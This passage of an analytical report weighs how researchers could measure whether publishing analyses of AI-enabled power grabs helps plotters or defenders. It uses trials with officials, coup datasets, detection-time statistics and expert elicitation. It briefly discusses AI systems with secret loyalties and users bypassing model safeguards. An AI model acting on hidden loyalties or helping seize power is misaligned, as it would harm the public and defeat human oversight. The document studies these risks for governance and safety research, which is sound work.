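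Using current models would avoid the guesswork, but the trial would measure uplift now rather than in a few years. An interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues complained that people often confuse how well users perform with AI now with how well they would perform a few years after a model's release. For a governance analysis, the later uplift could be higher or lower. A report on the misuse of military AI is of little practical use to someone who has no such AI. Once that person has a very capable model, the model may supply everything in the report and more. The report's uplift might therefore rise for a while and then fall, and a single trial would measure it at only one point in time.

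### Motive

If a trial instructs all its participants to plan a power grab, everyone in both groups makes an attempt, so the trial cannot show whether the analysis made anyone more willing to try.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats motivation as something that can distort results. Access to AI may make people try harder, so the guidelines recommend recording time spent and effort, and reporting results with and without an adjustment for time. This makes sense when measuring how much a tool improves skill. In a study of power grabs, a change in motivation may be the largest effect, and adjusting for it would remove part of what researchers want to measure.

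Researchers could instead ask people about their ambitions before and after reading. The guidelines list reasons to distrust the answers, including that participants guess what a study is about and adjust their behaviour, and that they shade their answers to look good. Few people would admit to a stranger that they had become more interested in overthrowing the government. Those who did would probably be joking, and students with no route to power could sincerely say so without consequence.

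### The danger of a realistic trial

A more realistic trial would fix these weaknesses, but it would help powerful people prepare real power grabs. Researchers would recruit serving officials, let them plan against their own institutions, give them the strongest available AI and follow them for years. Half of the officials, chosen at random, would also get the power-grab analysis being tested.

Two ordinary rules of research ethics could cause harm in this trial. The guidelines suggest offering the control group the aid once a study is over, for fairness, but this would spread whatever harm the analysis could do to the rest of the participants. They also recommend publishing all the study materials so that others can repeat the work, which would put the participants' plans online. Paskov and colleagues describe a partial solution for sensitive studies, in which outside advisers review the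 risks and only approved readers see the full results. That protects the documents, but the participants would still know what they had learned.

Biosecurity researchers avoid much of this trade-off by using harmless materials, but nobody can safely practise a power grab on a real country. Simulations are the closest substitute. Researchers can use them to compare teams with and without a document, but the participants know that nobody will be shot or imprisoned.

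### Randomising texts instead of readers

These obstacles rule out a trial of the whole process from a publication to a seizure of power. Researchers can still run trials of separate steps, testing whether officials notice a text, believe it and act on it, as long as the text is about something harmless.

Researchers can even run a trial on published texts if they have enough of them to withhold some. According to Irish Legal News' *Wikipedia articles influencing decision-making of Irish judges*, staff and students at Maynooth University drafted 154 Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court cases, published half in 2019 and 2020, and withheld the rest. Any judge could read the published articles, so the researchers had no control group of judges and compared cases instead. Judges became more likely to cite the cases with a published article. In MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial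 behavior*, Neil Thompson, the study's lead author, says that choosing the articles at random let the team show causation.

In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes an experiment with a related design. Zelizer briefed each of about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on four bills picked at random from 16 real bills. This gives about 1,200 legislator-bill pairs, 300 of them with a briefing, so a small number of officials can still produce a useful comparison. Legislators may have passed the information on to one another, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were.

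A similar trial could test part of the case for publishing governance analyses. Researchers might collect 60 minor gaps in the oversight of government software, publish reports on a random half, and count how many gaps officials had closed two years later. This would measure how often defenders act on a warning, but not how often attackers do, because attacks through any one gap would be too rare to count. If the gaps were serious, publishing half of them could also be reckless, and so could keeping the other half secret.

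When researchers cannot randomise, they can sometimes use events that approximate random assignment. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that AI companies often release products in stages, which lets researchers compare people who get access early with people who get it late. Reports usually appear everywhere at once, but a translation that came out a year later in some languages might allow a similar comparison.

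Attention is the easiest link to test. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Different versions of the email offered a story, expert information or background on the organisation. LSE's summary of the results, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), reports that stories engaged legislators as much as expert information did. If that holds for other readers, the invented scenarios in a governance analysis may attract as much attention as its evidence. But opening an email doesn't show that a reader went on to change a policy.

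### What Brazilian mayors did with research

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) traced the effect of research further, among Brazilian mayors, who hold real power. The mayors are directly elected and personally control many local policies, and Hjort and colleagues compare their role to that of a head of state.

Their first experiment, on beliefs, involved 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores locally. They then learned the location and sample size of one randomly chosen study of such a programme, and could bid for its results with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they were willing to give up the equivalent of about $36. Some received the results free, so that the experiment did not depend only on the keenest bidders. The officials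 then estimated the effect again.

The change can be written as a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − *π*) × old belief + *π* × study result

The weight *π* is 0 for someone who ignores the study and 1 for someone who adopts its result outright. In the first round it averaged about 0.37. An official who had expected a gain of 0.2 standard deviations (a common unit for test scores) and read that a study had found 0.5 would revise that estimate to about 0.31. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but no more to studies from developing countries than to those from the United States.

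Officials' responses varied widely around the average. About a quarter did not change their estimate, 15% moved away from the study's result, and 13% overshot it. Some of this variation came from rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1. It still matters for power grabs, where the total risk may depend on a few unusual readers. A report that convinces only one official in 100 that success is certain could be more dangerous than one that slightly shifts the estimates of all 100.

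The second experiment measured whether mayors acted on research. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. Several trials had found that such letters make people more likely to pay. Of the mayors invited, 37.9% came, compared with less than 1% of the 937 who were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them.

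Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% in the control group. Averaged over everyone invited, including those who didn't attend, the increase is roughly four points. The 10.3-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Under the stricter standard that the guidelines propose for claims about AI, this would count as suggestive at most. The estimates were similar when Hjort and colleagues used only the mayors' answers or only those of finance staff, which makes it less likely that mayors were telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

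So a short presentation can probably change what a government does more than a year later. Hjort and colleagues say they cannot be sure why. The evidence may have persuaded the mayors, or the presentation may only have told them that reminder letters existed or reminded them that unpaid taxes were a problem. If evidence persuades officials, leaving it out of a governance analysis makes the analysis less useful to a power-grabber, but if hearing of the idea is enough, a one-line summary in a newspaper helps a power-grabber as much as the full report.

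### What US cities did with their own results

Officials who commission research do not always use it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. Conditions for adoption were close to ideal, because city staff had helped design the messages, legal and political objections had been dealt with in advance, and the changes were cheap. Starting in 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department involved whether it had since used any of the tested messages, and found that departments had done so in 27% of the trials.

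The strength of the results made little difference to which messages cities adopted. Cities adopted 25% of the messages that had no effect or a negative one, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a significant positive effect. In a policy brief on the study, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that 118 researchers and practitioners had predicted adoption rates of 11%, 23% and 47%, respectively.

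Whether the city already sent a message of that kind mattered far more. When the trial had changed an existing letter or email, cities kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%). When the trial had introduced a new one, they continued it in 6 of 52 (12%). DellaVigna and colleagues did not randomise whether a message already existed, so something else about the departments could explain the gap. But the gap was just as wide when they compared trials within the same city, and it appeared for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. They attribute it to organisational inertia, because somebody already has the job of sending an existing letter, while a new one needs staff, a routine and a manager who cares. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the session had a larger effect in places that already sent reminders.

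Inertia limits both sides in a power grab. An ambitious official who reads about a new way to use AI would still have to build an organisation around it, and most people do not get round to far easier things. Defenders have the same trouble, because many of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose, such as new audits, resemble the new letters more than the revised ones.

Whether publishing is safe could depend on whether inertia holds back defenders more than would-be power-grabbers. In the invented example, learning by defenders cut the ten-year risk from 0.242% to 0.198%, just below the baseline of 0.2%. If defenders achieve only 27% of that cut because most of them never act, the risk ends at about 0.230% and the publication becomes harmful. If inertia also weakens the would-be power-grabbers' gains by the same proportion, the publication remains slightly beneficial. Neither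 experiment shows which case is closer to the truth, because neither included anyone who was trying to do harm.

Researchers also cannot build an estimate by multiplying attendance from one study, belief from another and adoption from a third. The studies covered different officials and policies, and the people who choose to read something are usually the ones most inclined to act on it. The estimate would also cover only the decision to act, which is enough for a mayor to send reminder letters but not for a leader to seize power, because that requires a great many people to go along with it.

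Even the adoption figure alone does not transfer to power grabs. Attending the session in Brazil added 10.3 percentage points to a base of 31.7%, an increase of about a third. If reading a governance analysis had the same effect on an official with a 2% chance of attempting a power grab, that chance would rise to 12.3% if we add the same number of points, or to about 2.7% if we add a third. The experiment gives no grounds for choosing the second figure over the first, or over no change at all, even though the second sounds more reasonable.

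## What coup statistics and real cases can show

Political scientists have counted coups for decades, so another way to look for uplift is to check whether attempts become more frequent or more successful after a publication. This method needs no volunteers or invented countries, and it measures real seizures of power instead of a proxy. But the relevant events are extremely rare, and a change in their number could have many causes.

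### What the datasets count

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, published a list of coups that they still update. They count illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. An attempt is successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. VOA's *By The Numbers* gives their totals up to early October 2023:

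| Region | Attempts since 1950 | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 220 | 109 | 50% |
| Latin America | 146 | 70 | 48% |
| East Asia | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| Middle East | 44 | 21 | 48% |
| Europe | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| South Asia | 16 | 10 | 63% |
| World | 492 | 245 | 50% |

The University of Illinois keeps a larger list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*. It covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. The success rate is 54%, or 41% if the conspiracies are counted as failures. The list has nearly 400 more attempts than Powell and Thyne's. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counts as a coup, since the extra years alone are unlikely to explain it.

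Both teams also revise their data. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne warned that updates in the following weeks would substantially revise theirs. The Cline Center withdrew the files of one version because it had wrongly labelled a single event a conspiracy. Small corrections like this could change the result of a study of two or three coups, though they would hardly affect a study of hundreds.

Powell and Thyne's definition also leaves out much of what worries researchers about AI-enabled power grabs. The target must be the sitting executive, so a president who illegally entrenches their own power does not count. The perpetrators must have formal ties to the government, which excludes the head of a private AI company. Of the actors whom Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to seize power using AI, only military officials fit the definition well.

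Very few recorded attempts took place in rich, established democracies. The six regions in the table account for all 492 attempts, so none were recorded in the United States or Canada. Europe's 17 include some against dictatorships, such as the Portuguese coup of 1974. Powell told VOA that coups have become increasingly limited to the poorest countries. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh, 2022) reports that the eight countries with coup attempts between February 2021 and February 2022 were all in the poorest fifth of the world by income per person, and that the monitoring organisation Freedom House rated none of them Free.

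This record is only limited reassurance about AI, because the old rate will no longer be a good guide if AI can replace the soldiers and officials who would refuse to cooperate.

### Cases since April 2025

As of early December 2026, there is no documented attempt at an AI-enabled power grab. Soldiers have attempted several conventional coups since Davidson and colleagues published their report. In late 2025, coups succeeded in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and one failed in Benin. Niger's ruler, General Tiani, survived a coup attempt in August 2026. According to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup*, the threat came from within the army, and Tiani relied on Russia's Africa Corps to suppress the plotters. None of these attempts is known to have relied on advanced AI.

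The nearest case is the US military operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, on 3 January 2026. Martinez (2026), in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, cites a journalist's account of a US court ruling that confirmed the use of Anthropic's model Claude. Despite the headline, Claude's role remains undisclosed, so outsiders can't judge whether the operation depended on it. The operation also would not count as a coup in Powell and Thyne's data, because they exclude takeovers led by foreign governments. For example, they left out the fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 because Tanzania's army was responsible.

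We can infer less from the absence of documented cases when the methods are slower or more secretive. A leader who used AI to weaken courts and auditors over several years might never do anything that observers would date and record as an attempt. Davidson and colleagues also describe the risk of AI systems with secret loyalties, which would by design be hard to notice before someone used them.

### How long it would take to notice a doubled rate

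Suppose attempts in the relevant countries occur once in 20 years on average, and a publication doubles the rate. A researcher counts attempts after the publication and concludes that the rate has risen if the count reaches some threshold. The researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (a one-sided 5% test with 80% power).

If attempts occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them follows the Poisson distribution:

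P(*k*) = *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

Here *m* is the number of attempts the researcher expects over the whole period. The threshold must be high enough that the count has at most a 5% chance of reaching it when *m* attempts are expected, and low enough that the count has at least an 80% chance of reaching it when 2*m* are expected. The shortest period that meets both conditions has *m* ≈ 9.06 and a threshold of 15 attempts. At one attempt every 20 years, that period is about 181 years.

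The table gives the same calculation for other effects, with the last row rounded.

| Effect of the publication on the rate | Years of data needed | Attempts needed to conclude that the rate rose |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 6 | 2 |
| Three times as high | 61 | 7 |
| Twice as high | 181 | 15 |
| 10% higher | About 12,800 | About 680 |

An enormous effect could be detected within a few years, but detecting a 10% rise, as in the earlier invented example, would take longer than states have existed.

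Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the researcher already knows the exact rate before publication. If the researcher had to estimate that rate from an equally long period before publication, detecting a doubling would take roughly 360 years of data before publication and another 360 after.

A study of the whole world would have enough events. Singh gives an average of 3.7 coup attempts a year over the three decades before 2022, and at that rate nine attempts would be expected in less than two and a half years. But nearly all of them would be conventional coups in poor countries, where a report about advanced AI is least likely to have made a difference.

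A worldwide count can also rise sharply for reasons unrelated to a publication. Singh counts nine attempts in the year to February 2022. If the true rate were 3.7 a year, a count at least that high would occur about 1.4% of the time. If Davidson and colleagues had published their report in January 2021, a simple before-and-after test would have found a significant increase in coups afterwards. The 1.4% figure exaggerates how surprising that year was, because the year was chosen for its high count. But a researcher who had published just before it would not have chosen it that way, and so would have had no such reason to doubt the result.

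Success rates are also hard to interpret. VOA reports that coups in Africa have become more effective, with nine of 14 attempts succeeding between 2020 and 2023 (64%), compared with eight of 22 in the 2000s (36%). The 95% confidence interval for nine successes in 14 attempts is about 35% to 87%, so the underlying rate may not have changed.

### What 20 quiet months rule out

Davidson and colleagues published their report on 15 April 2025, nearly 20 months ago. Statisticians can interpret a period without events using a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event occurs at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* years without an event, rates of up to about 3/*n* a year remain plausible.

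Twenty months without a documented AI-enabled attempt rule out only rates above about 1.8 a year (3 divided by 1.67 years). That is almost half the worldwide rate for coups of every kind. Ruling out a rate above one attempt in 20 years would take 60 years without an attempt.

The quiet period also provides little evidence about which of the two rates in the invented example is correct. If attempts occur on average once every 20 years, there is a 92% chance of seeing none in 20 months. If the publication doubled that rate, the chance is still 85%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now assign a probability of about 48% to the doubled rate.

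All of this assumes a constant rate, which is unrealistic. In April 2025 AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, so an early period without cases is unsurprising whether or not anyone learned from the report. That period is therefore even weaker evidence about later years than the rule of three implies.

### Attributing a rise to a publication

If attempts became more common, researchers would still have to estimate how many would have happened without the publication. An online report reaches every country on the same day, so there is no unexposed group of countries to compare against. Researchers can only compare attempts before and after publication, and that difference includes the effects of everything else that changed.

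The most important other change is that AI systems have become much more capable since April 2025, and they will probably continue to improve. If several AI-enabled attempts took place in 2029, better AI would be an obvious explanation, and researchers could not tell from the timing alone whether publications had contributed.

A statistical model could in principle estimate how many coups to expect without the publication, but there is no agreed model. According to *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (2016), researchers have proposed about 100 possible causes of coups without settling on a basic set. The paper tests 66 of them in more than three million combinations. A researcher free to choose among so many models could probably find some in which a publication appears to have led to more coups and others in which it does not.

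*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) instead builds on global games, which are models of people who must decide whether to join a risky action without knowing exactly how strong their opponent is or what others will do. The paper separately estimates how much people would gain from taking part in a successful coup, how strong the regime is, and how good potential participants' information is. These estimates would help to distinguish policies that make coups less frequent (*a* in the formula for uplift) from those that make them less likely to succeed (*s*).

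A publication could affect all three. It might make power look more valuable, prompt a government to strengthen its defences, or give potential participants more information about the regime. A researcher could change these quantities in the model and calculate the result, but would first have to assume how much the publication changed each one, which is unknown.

Direct evidence from the perpetrators is also scarce. Coup plotters hide what they read and whom they consult, and those who succeed can later invent a more flattering history. Researchers can use case studies to investigate whether a particular plotter used a particular text.

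There is even less data on defenders' successes, because nobody can count the attempts they deterred. The Cline Center has recorded 281 conspiracies, so researchers can count some coups that never began, but only if someone discovered them. If a publication helped auditors recognise plots, the number of known conspiracies might rise even as the danger fell.

### Whether coups spread by example

For half a century, political scientists have studied whether a coup in one country makes a coup in another more likely, an effect they call coup contagion. The question is similar to the one about publications, but the data are much better. A successful coup abroad is far more conspicuous than a research report and could influence officers in similar ways, by giving them the idea, showing them a method or convincing them that they would get away with it.

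Li and Thompson (1975), in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis*, studied coups from 1946 to 1970. They compared the yearly numbers with the pattern expected if coups were independent, and checked whether a region's yearly total was related to its earlier totals. They found evidence that coups spread, although the evidence varied by region and period.

Coups can cluster without influencing one another. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, give the example of a region where coups are ten times as common as in Europe. A coup there is ten times as likely to be followed by another nearby, even if no plotter pays attention to events abroad. A recession or a change in superpower policy can also cause coups in several countries at once. Li and Thompson did not adjust for such differences between regions and years.

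Miller and colleagues used Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2010 to test whether successful coups elsewhere predicted an attempt in a given country and year. They ran nearly 1.2 million models rather than relying on one, varying, among other things, the period in which an earlier coup could have an influence and the other causes they adjusted for. They also linked countries in seven ways, including by region, trade, alliance and shared language.

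Only 2.1% of the models showed a statistically significant increase in coups, compared with the 2.5% or so that a standard test would produce by chance if coups had no influence on one another. When Miller and colleagues applied the same method to other events, they found good evidence that protests and transitions to democracy spread between countries. The failure to find coup contagion therefore does not simply mean that the method cannot detect influence.

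They suggest that officers have little to learn from coups abroad, because they already know how to use force and care mainly about loyalties in their own army. Officers who had plotted coups in West Africa told Singh much the same in interviews: they knew about coups in other countries but did not consider them relevant to their own plans. If this is right, officers may also gain little from general accounts of how coups happen. But AI is new to most officers, and they may have a good deal to learn about it.

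Studies of single regions have produced conflicting results on whether coups spread. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021) lists findings that recent coups made further ones more likely among neighbours in Africa, and a study of 106 years in Latin America that found the opposite. Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou, the political scientists who wrote the article, thought the plotters of 2021 were probably not learning tactics from one another. The plotters may instead have learned that other countries would do little to punish them, which would have affected their beliefs about the odds.

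Powell has remained cautious about the statistics. He noted in *revisiting coup contagion* (2023) that people invoke coup contagion far more often than they test it, and that earlier research had found little evidence for it. Two years later, Ben Hammou and Powell argued more firmly in *Following the Free Officers* that plotters do learn from coups abroad (the study is announced in Ben Hammou 2025 and summarised by both in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*). Their main example is Egypt's Free Officers, who overthrew King Farouk in 1952. Officers then staged successful coups in Iraq in 1958 and in Yemen, Libya and Sudan between 1962 and 1969. They argue that the Egyptian coup became attractive to copy only after its leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had become a regional hero. Statistical tests often look for an effect within one to three years, so they would miss such a delayed effect.

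The criticism applies less to Miller and colleagues, who also tried periods of five and ten years. Ten years is long enough to include Iraq's coup but not Libya's, which came 17 years after Egypt's. But longer periods make false connections more likely, because many other things happen in the meantime. The best evidence for Egypt's influence is that later plotters modelled themselves on the Free Officers, which a count of coups would not reveal.

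Ben Hammou and Powell also point out that governments learn. Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered conspiracies between 1955 and 1969, and Britain and the United States helped allied monarchies protect themselves. Miller and colleagues found that after coups elsewhere in a region, governments tended to divide their ground forces among more separate organisations, which makes it harder for plotters to coordinate. The researchers found no sign that this reduced the number of attempts, so it probably does not explain the absence of contagion. A net effect near zero could still mean either that nobody learned or that plotters and governments learned about the same amount.

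The argument for contagion is difficult to refute because almost any sequence of coups is compatible with an influence that can take any number of years and that governments can cancel out. A claim that a publication had encouraged power grabs would be difficult to refute for the same reason. Researchers who study contagion at least have hundreds of coups on different dates, and can compare countries close to each one with countries far away. The Forethought report was published everywhere on a single date. If it inspired a coup after the same delay as the one between the coups in Egypt and Iraq, that coup would happen in 2031.

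## What expert elicitation can estimate

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of one report from coup records, but they could ask people who understand coups, security or AI to estimate it. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning such judgements into probabilities or ranges. A panel can finish within weeks and can consider events that have never happened, but it is much harder to find out whether its estimates are right.

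### How a panel reaches an estimate

When people are consulted informally, they stick too closely to the first number they hear (anchoring) and tend to be overconfident. The IDEA protocol, which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, reduces these faults. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and it grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions.

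A facilitator recruits a varied group of about 10 to 20 people. Each person researches the questions and answers them privately. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay near it. The facilitator shows everyone the answers under code names, and the group discusses why they differ. They don't have to agree, because the aim is to share evidence and find out whether people understood the question differently. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst averages the results.

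For quantities such as prices or populations, experts also say how sure they are that the truth lies within their range. The analyst uses this to convert all the ranges to the same level of confidence:

new lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

Here *B* is the best guess, *L* the lowest estimate, *C* the expert's stated confidence and *S* the common confidence level. The upper bound is calculated the same way. An expert who guesses 10 and is 60% sure that the answer lies between 6 and 14 gets an 80% range of about 4.7 to 15.3.

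In one example, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one participant expected 0.5 or less, but a single very high answer raised the first-round average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a larger test, in which 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the reef, and reports that the procedure improved their judgements. In both cases, researchers could see the improvement because someone later measured what happened on the reef.

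### Giving better judges more weight

A plain average of experts' estimates gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Weighting experts by reputation does not solve this, because age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will judge well. The best guide, according to Hemming and colleagues, is past performance on closely related tasks.

The mathematician Roger Cooke built a method called the classical model on that idea. Alongside the real questions, experts answer test questions whose answers only the analysts know. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices, then gave the best performers the most influence over the forecasts.

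*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that each expert's weight is the product of two scores, calibration and informativeness. An expert scores high on calibration if the truth falls within their ranges as often as they said it would, and high on informativeness if those ranges are narrow. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off can get no weight.

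In a common version of the method, experts name a value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values make four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calibration is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck:

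calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ))

*N* is the number of test questions, *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in band *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the share that did. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard measure of how far observed counts differ from expected ones. The table applies the formula to three invented experts who each answer 20 questions.

| Expert | True answers in the four bands | Calibration |
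|---|---|---|
| Slightly overconfident | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| Moderately overconfident | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 6, 4, 4, 6 | About 0.000001 |

If the first two experts give equally narrow ranges, the first gets about six times the weight of the second. The third gets almost no weight, regardless of reputation.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke and a colleague compared this weighting with two alternatives in 45 cases. The weighting scored higher than equal weights in 44 cases and was the best of the three methods in 27. But the comparison judged the methods by the classical model's own scores, which may have favoured it, and other studies have found that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse.

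Analysts could test a panel on power grabs by asking how many coup attempts Powell and Thyne recorded in a particular year, or how many of the 73 tested messages US cities went on to use. An expert who did well would have shown that they know how uncertain to be about related subjects, but not that they can judge how a president reacts to a research report. Test questions that are related to each other also provide less information than their number suggests, because an expert who misjudges one trend may get several answers wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

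### What the panel would be asked

Experts cannot usefully estimate the uplift of the Forethought report until someone specifies the actor, the period and the outcome. For example, the actor could be the leader of an established democracy with access to the best available AI, and the period could be ten years. Hemming and colleagues recommend asking about frequencies where possible, because people misread them less often than bare probabilities.

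| Question for the panel | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Without the report, how many of 10,000 such leaders would attempt a power grab? | Baseline chance of an attempt |
| How many of every 100 attempts would succeed? | Baseline chance of success |
| How many of 100 such leaders would read the report or hear its main ideas? | Reach |
| Of every 100 who did, how many would have had the same ideas anyway? | Existing knowledge |
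| For the others, by what percentage would the ideas change the risk of a successful power grab? | Strength of the effect |
| By what percentage would defenders who learned from the report change that risk? | Defenders' effect |

Suppose the panel estimates that half of these leaders would hear the ideas, that 70% of those would have had them anyway, and that the ideas raise the risk by 40% for the remaining 30%. The average increase is 0.5 × 0.3 × 40%, or 6%, which would raise a baseline risk of 0.2% to 0.212%.

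Splitting the question into parts shows where experts disagree. Two experts may both answer 6%, one because he thinks few leaders would hear of the report and the other because she thinks most would hear of it but learn little. More research on who reads such reports could change the first expert's estimate but probably not the second's.

But splitting the estimate into parts also shows how much is unknown. Suppose the panel can say only that the report would reach between 20% and 80% of leaders, that between 10% and 60% of those reached would learn something new, and that the ideas would then raise the risk by between 5% and 100%. The average rise could be anything from 0.1% to 48%. All three parts are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so a sensible range would be narrower, though still wide. The parts may also be connected, because a leader who seeks out the report may be more willing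 than most to use it. The panel would therefore have to estimate the rise in risk for leaders who hear the ideas, not for leaders in general.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes a similar approach in biology, using tests of AI models to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty. This is weaker support than it appears, because the report they reviewed already contained an estimate. Under the IDEA protocol, the facilitator would have withheld such background until everyone had made a first estimate.

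### How accurate experts have been

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political experts. From the 1980s to 2003, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He typically asked them to estimate the chances of three possible futures, such as more of something, less of it or no change. On average, their forecasts were little better than giving all three the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened.

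Later work was more encouraging. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which rival teams forecast world events. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, which identified the first superforecasters. Hemming and colleagues report that the tournament supported much of the IDEA protocol, including varied groups and a second round of estimates, and confirmed that past performance on similar questions identifies the most valuable experts. Forecasters usually learned within about a year whether they had been right, so they could improve and the organisers could tell who forecast well.

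Forecasters rarely get feedback on their estimates of catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts between June and October 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its article *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* says that the organisers kept one question out of the main tournament because they worried that discussing it could spread dangerous information. They put questions about engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey. A panel on power grabs would have the same problem, because the facilitator is supposed to ask what could make an estimate high, and a good answer might describe how to misuse the publication.

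A later study by the institute, on biological risk from AI, is a close model for a panel on publications. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then asked how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities, and again if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

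The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The three estimates cover the baseline risk, the risk after attackers gain a capability, and the risk after defenders respond. Researchers could use the same design to estimate the gross and net uplift of a publication, although nobody can check whether these three estimates are correct.

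Williams and colleagues could check some forecasts about AI itself. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about solving problems with difficult laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists score an average of 22.1% on questions in their own fields, and that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Most participants in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on this test until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

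The median expert had said that this achievement would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. A later survey suggests that it did not have that effect on estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in August 2025 or later. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about the test result. Still, experts may be poor at predicting how an event would change their estimates. Most questions about a publication require such a prediction, because they ask how the risk would change if somebody read it.

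Parry and colleagues also asked for predictions of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Superforecasters did best and virologists worst:

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. If the differences are real, the reason may be that people who had mastered the techniques had forgotten how hard they are for a beginner. Coup scholars and AI researchers could make the same mistake about power grabs and overestimate what a reader could do with a report.

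The superforecasters' advantage does not extend to the last column. Uplift depends on the comparison between the trial's groups, and the virologists' forecast of that ratio was closer to the actual one. The trial's confidence interval includes both forecasts, however, so it was too imprecise to show which forecast was better. A panellist who estimates a baseline well may therefore be no better than others at estimating what a publication adds to it.

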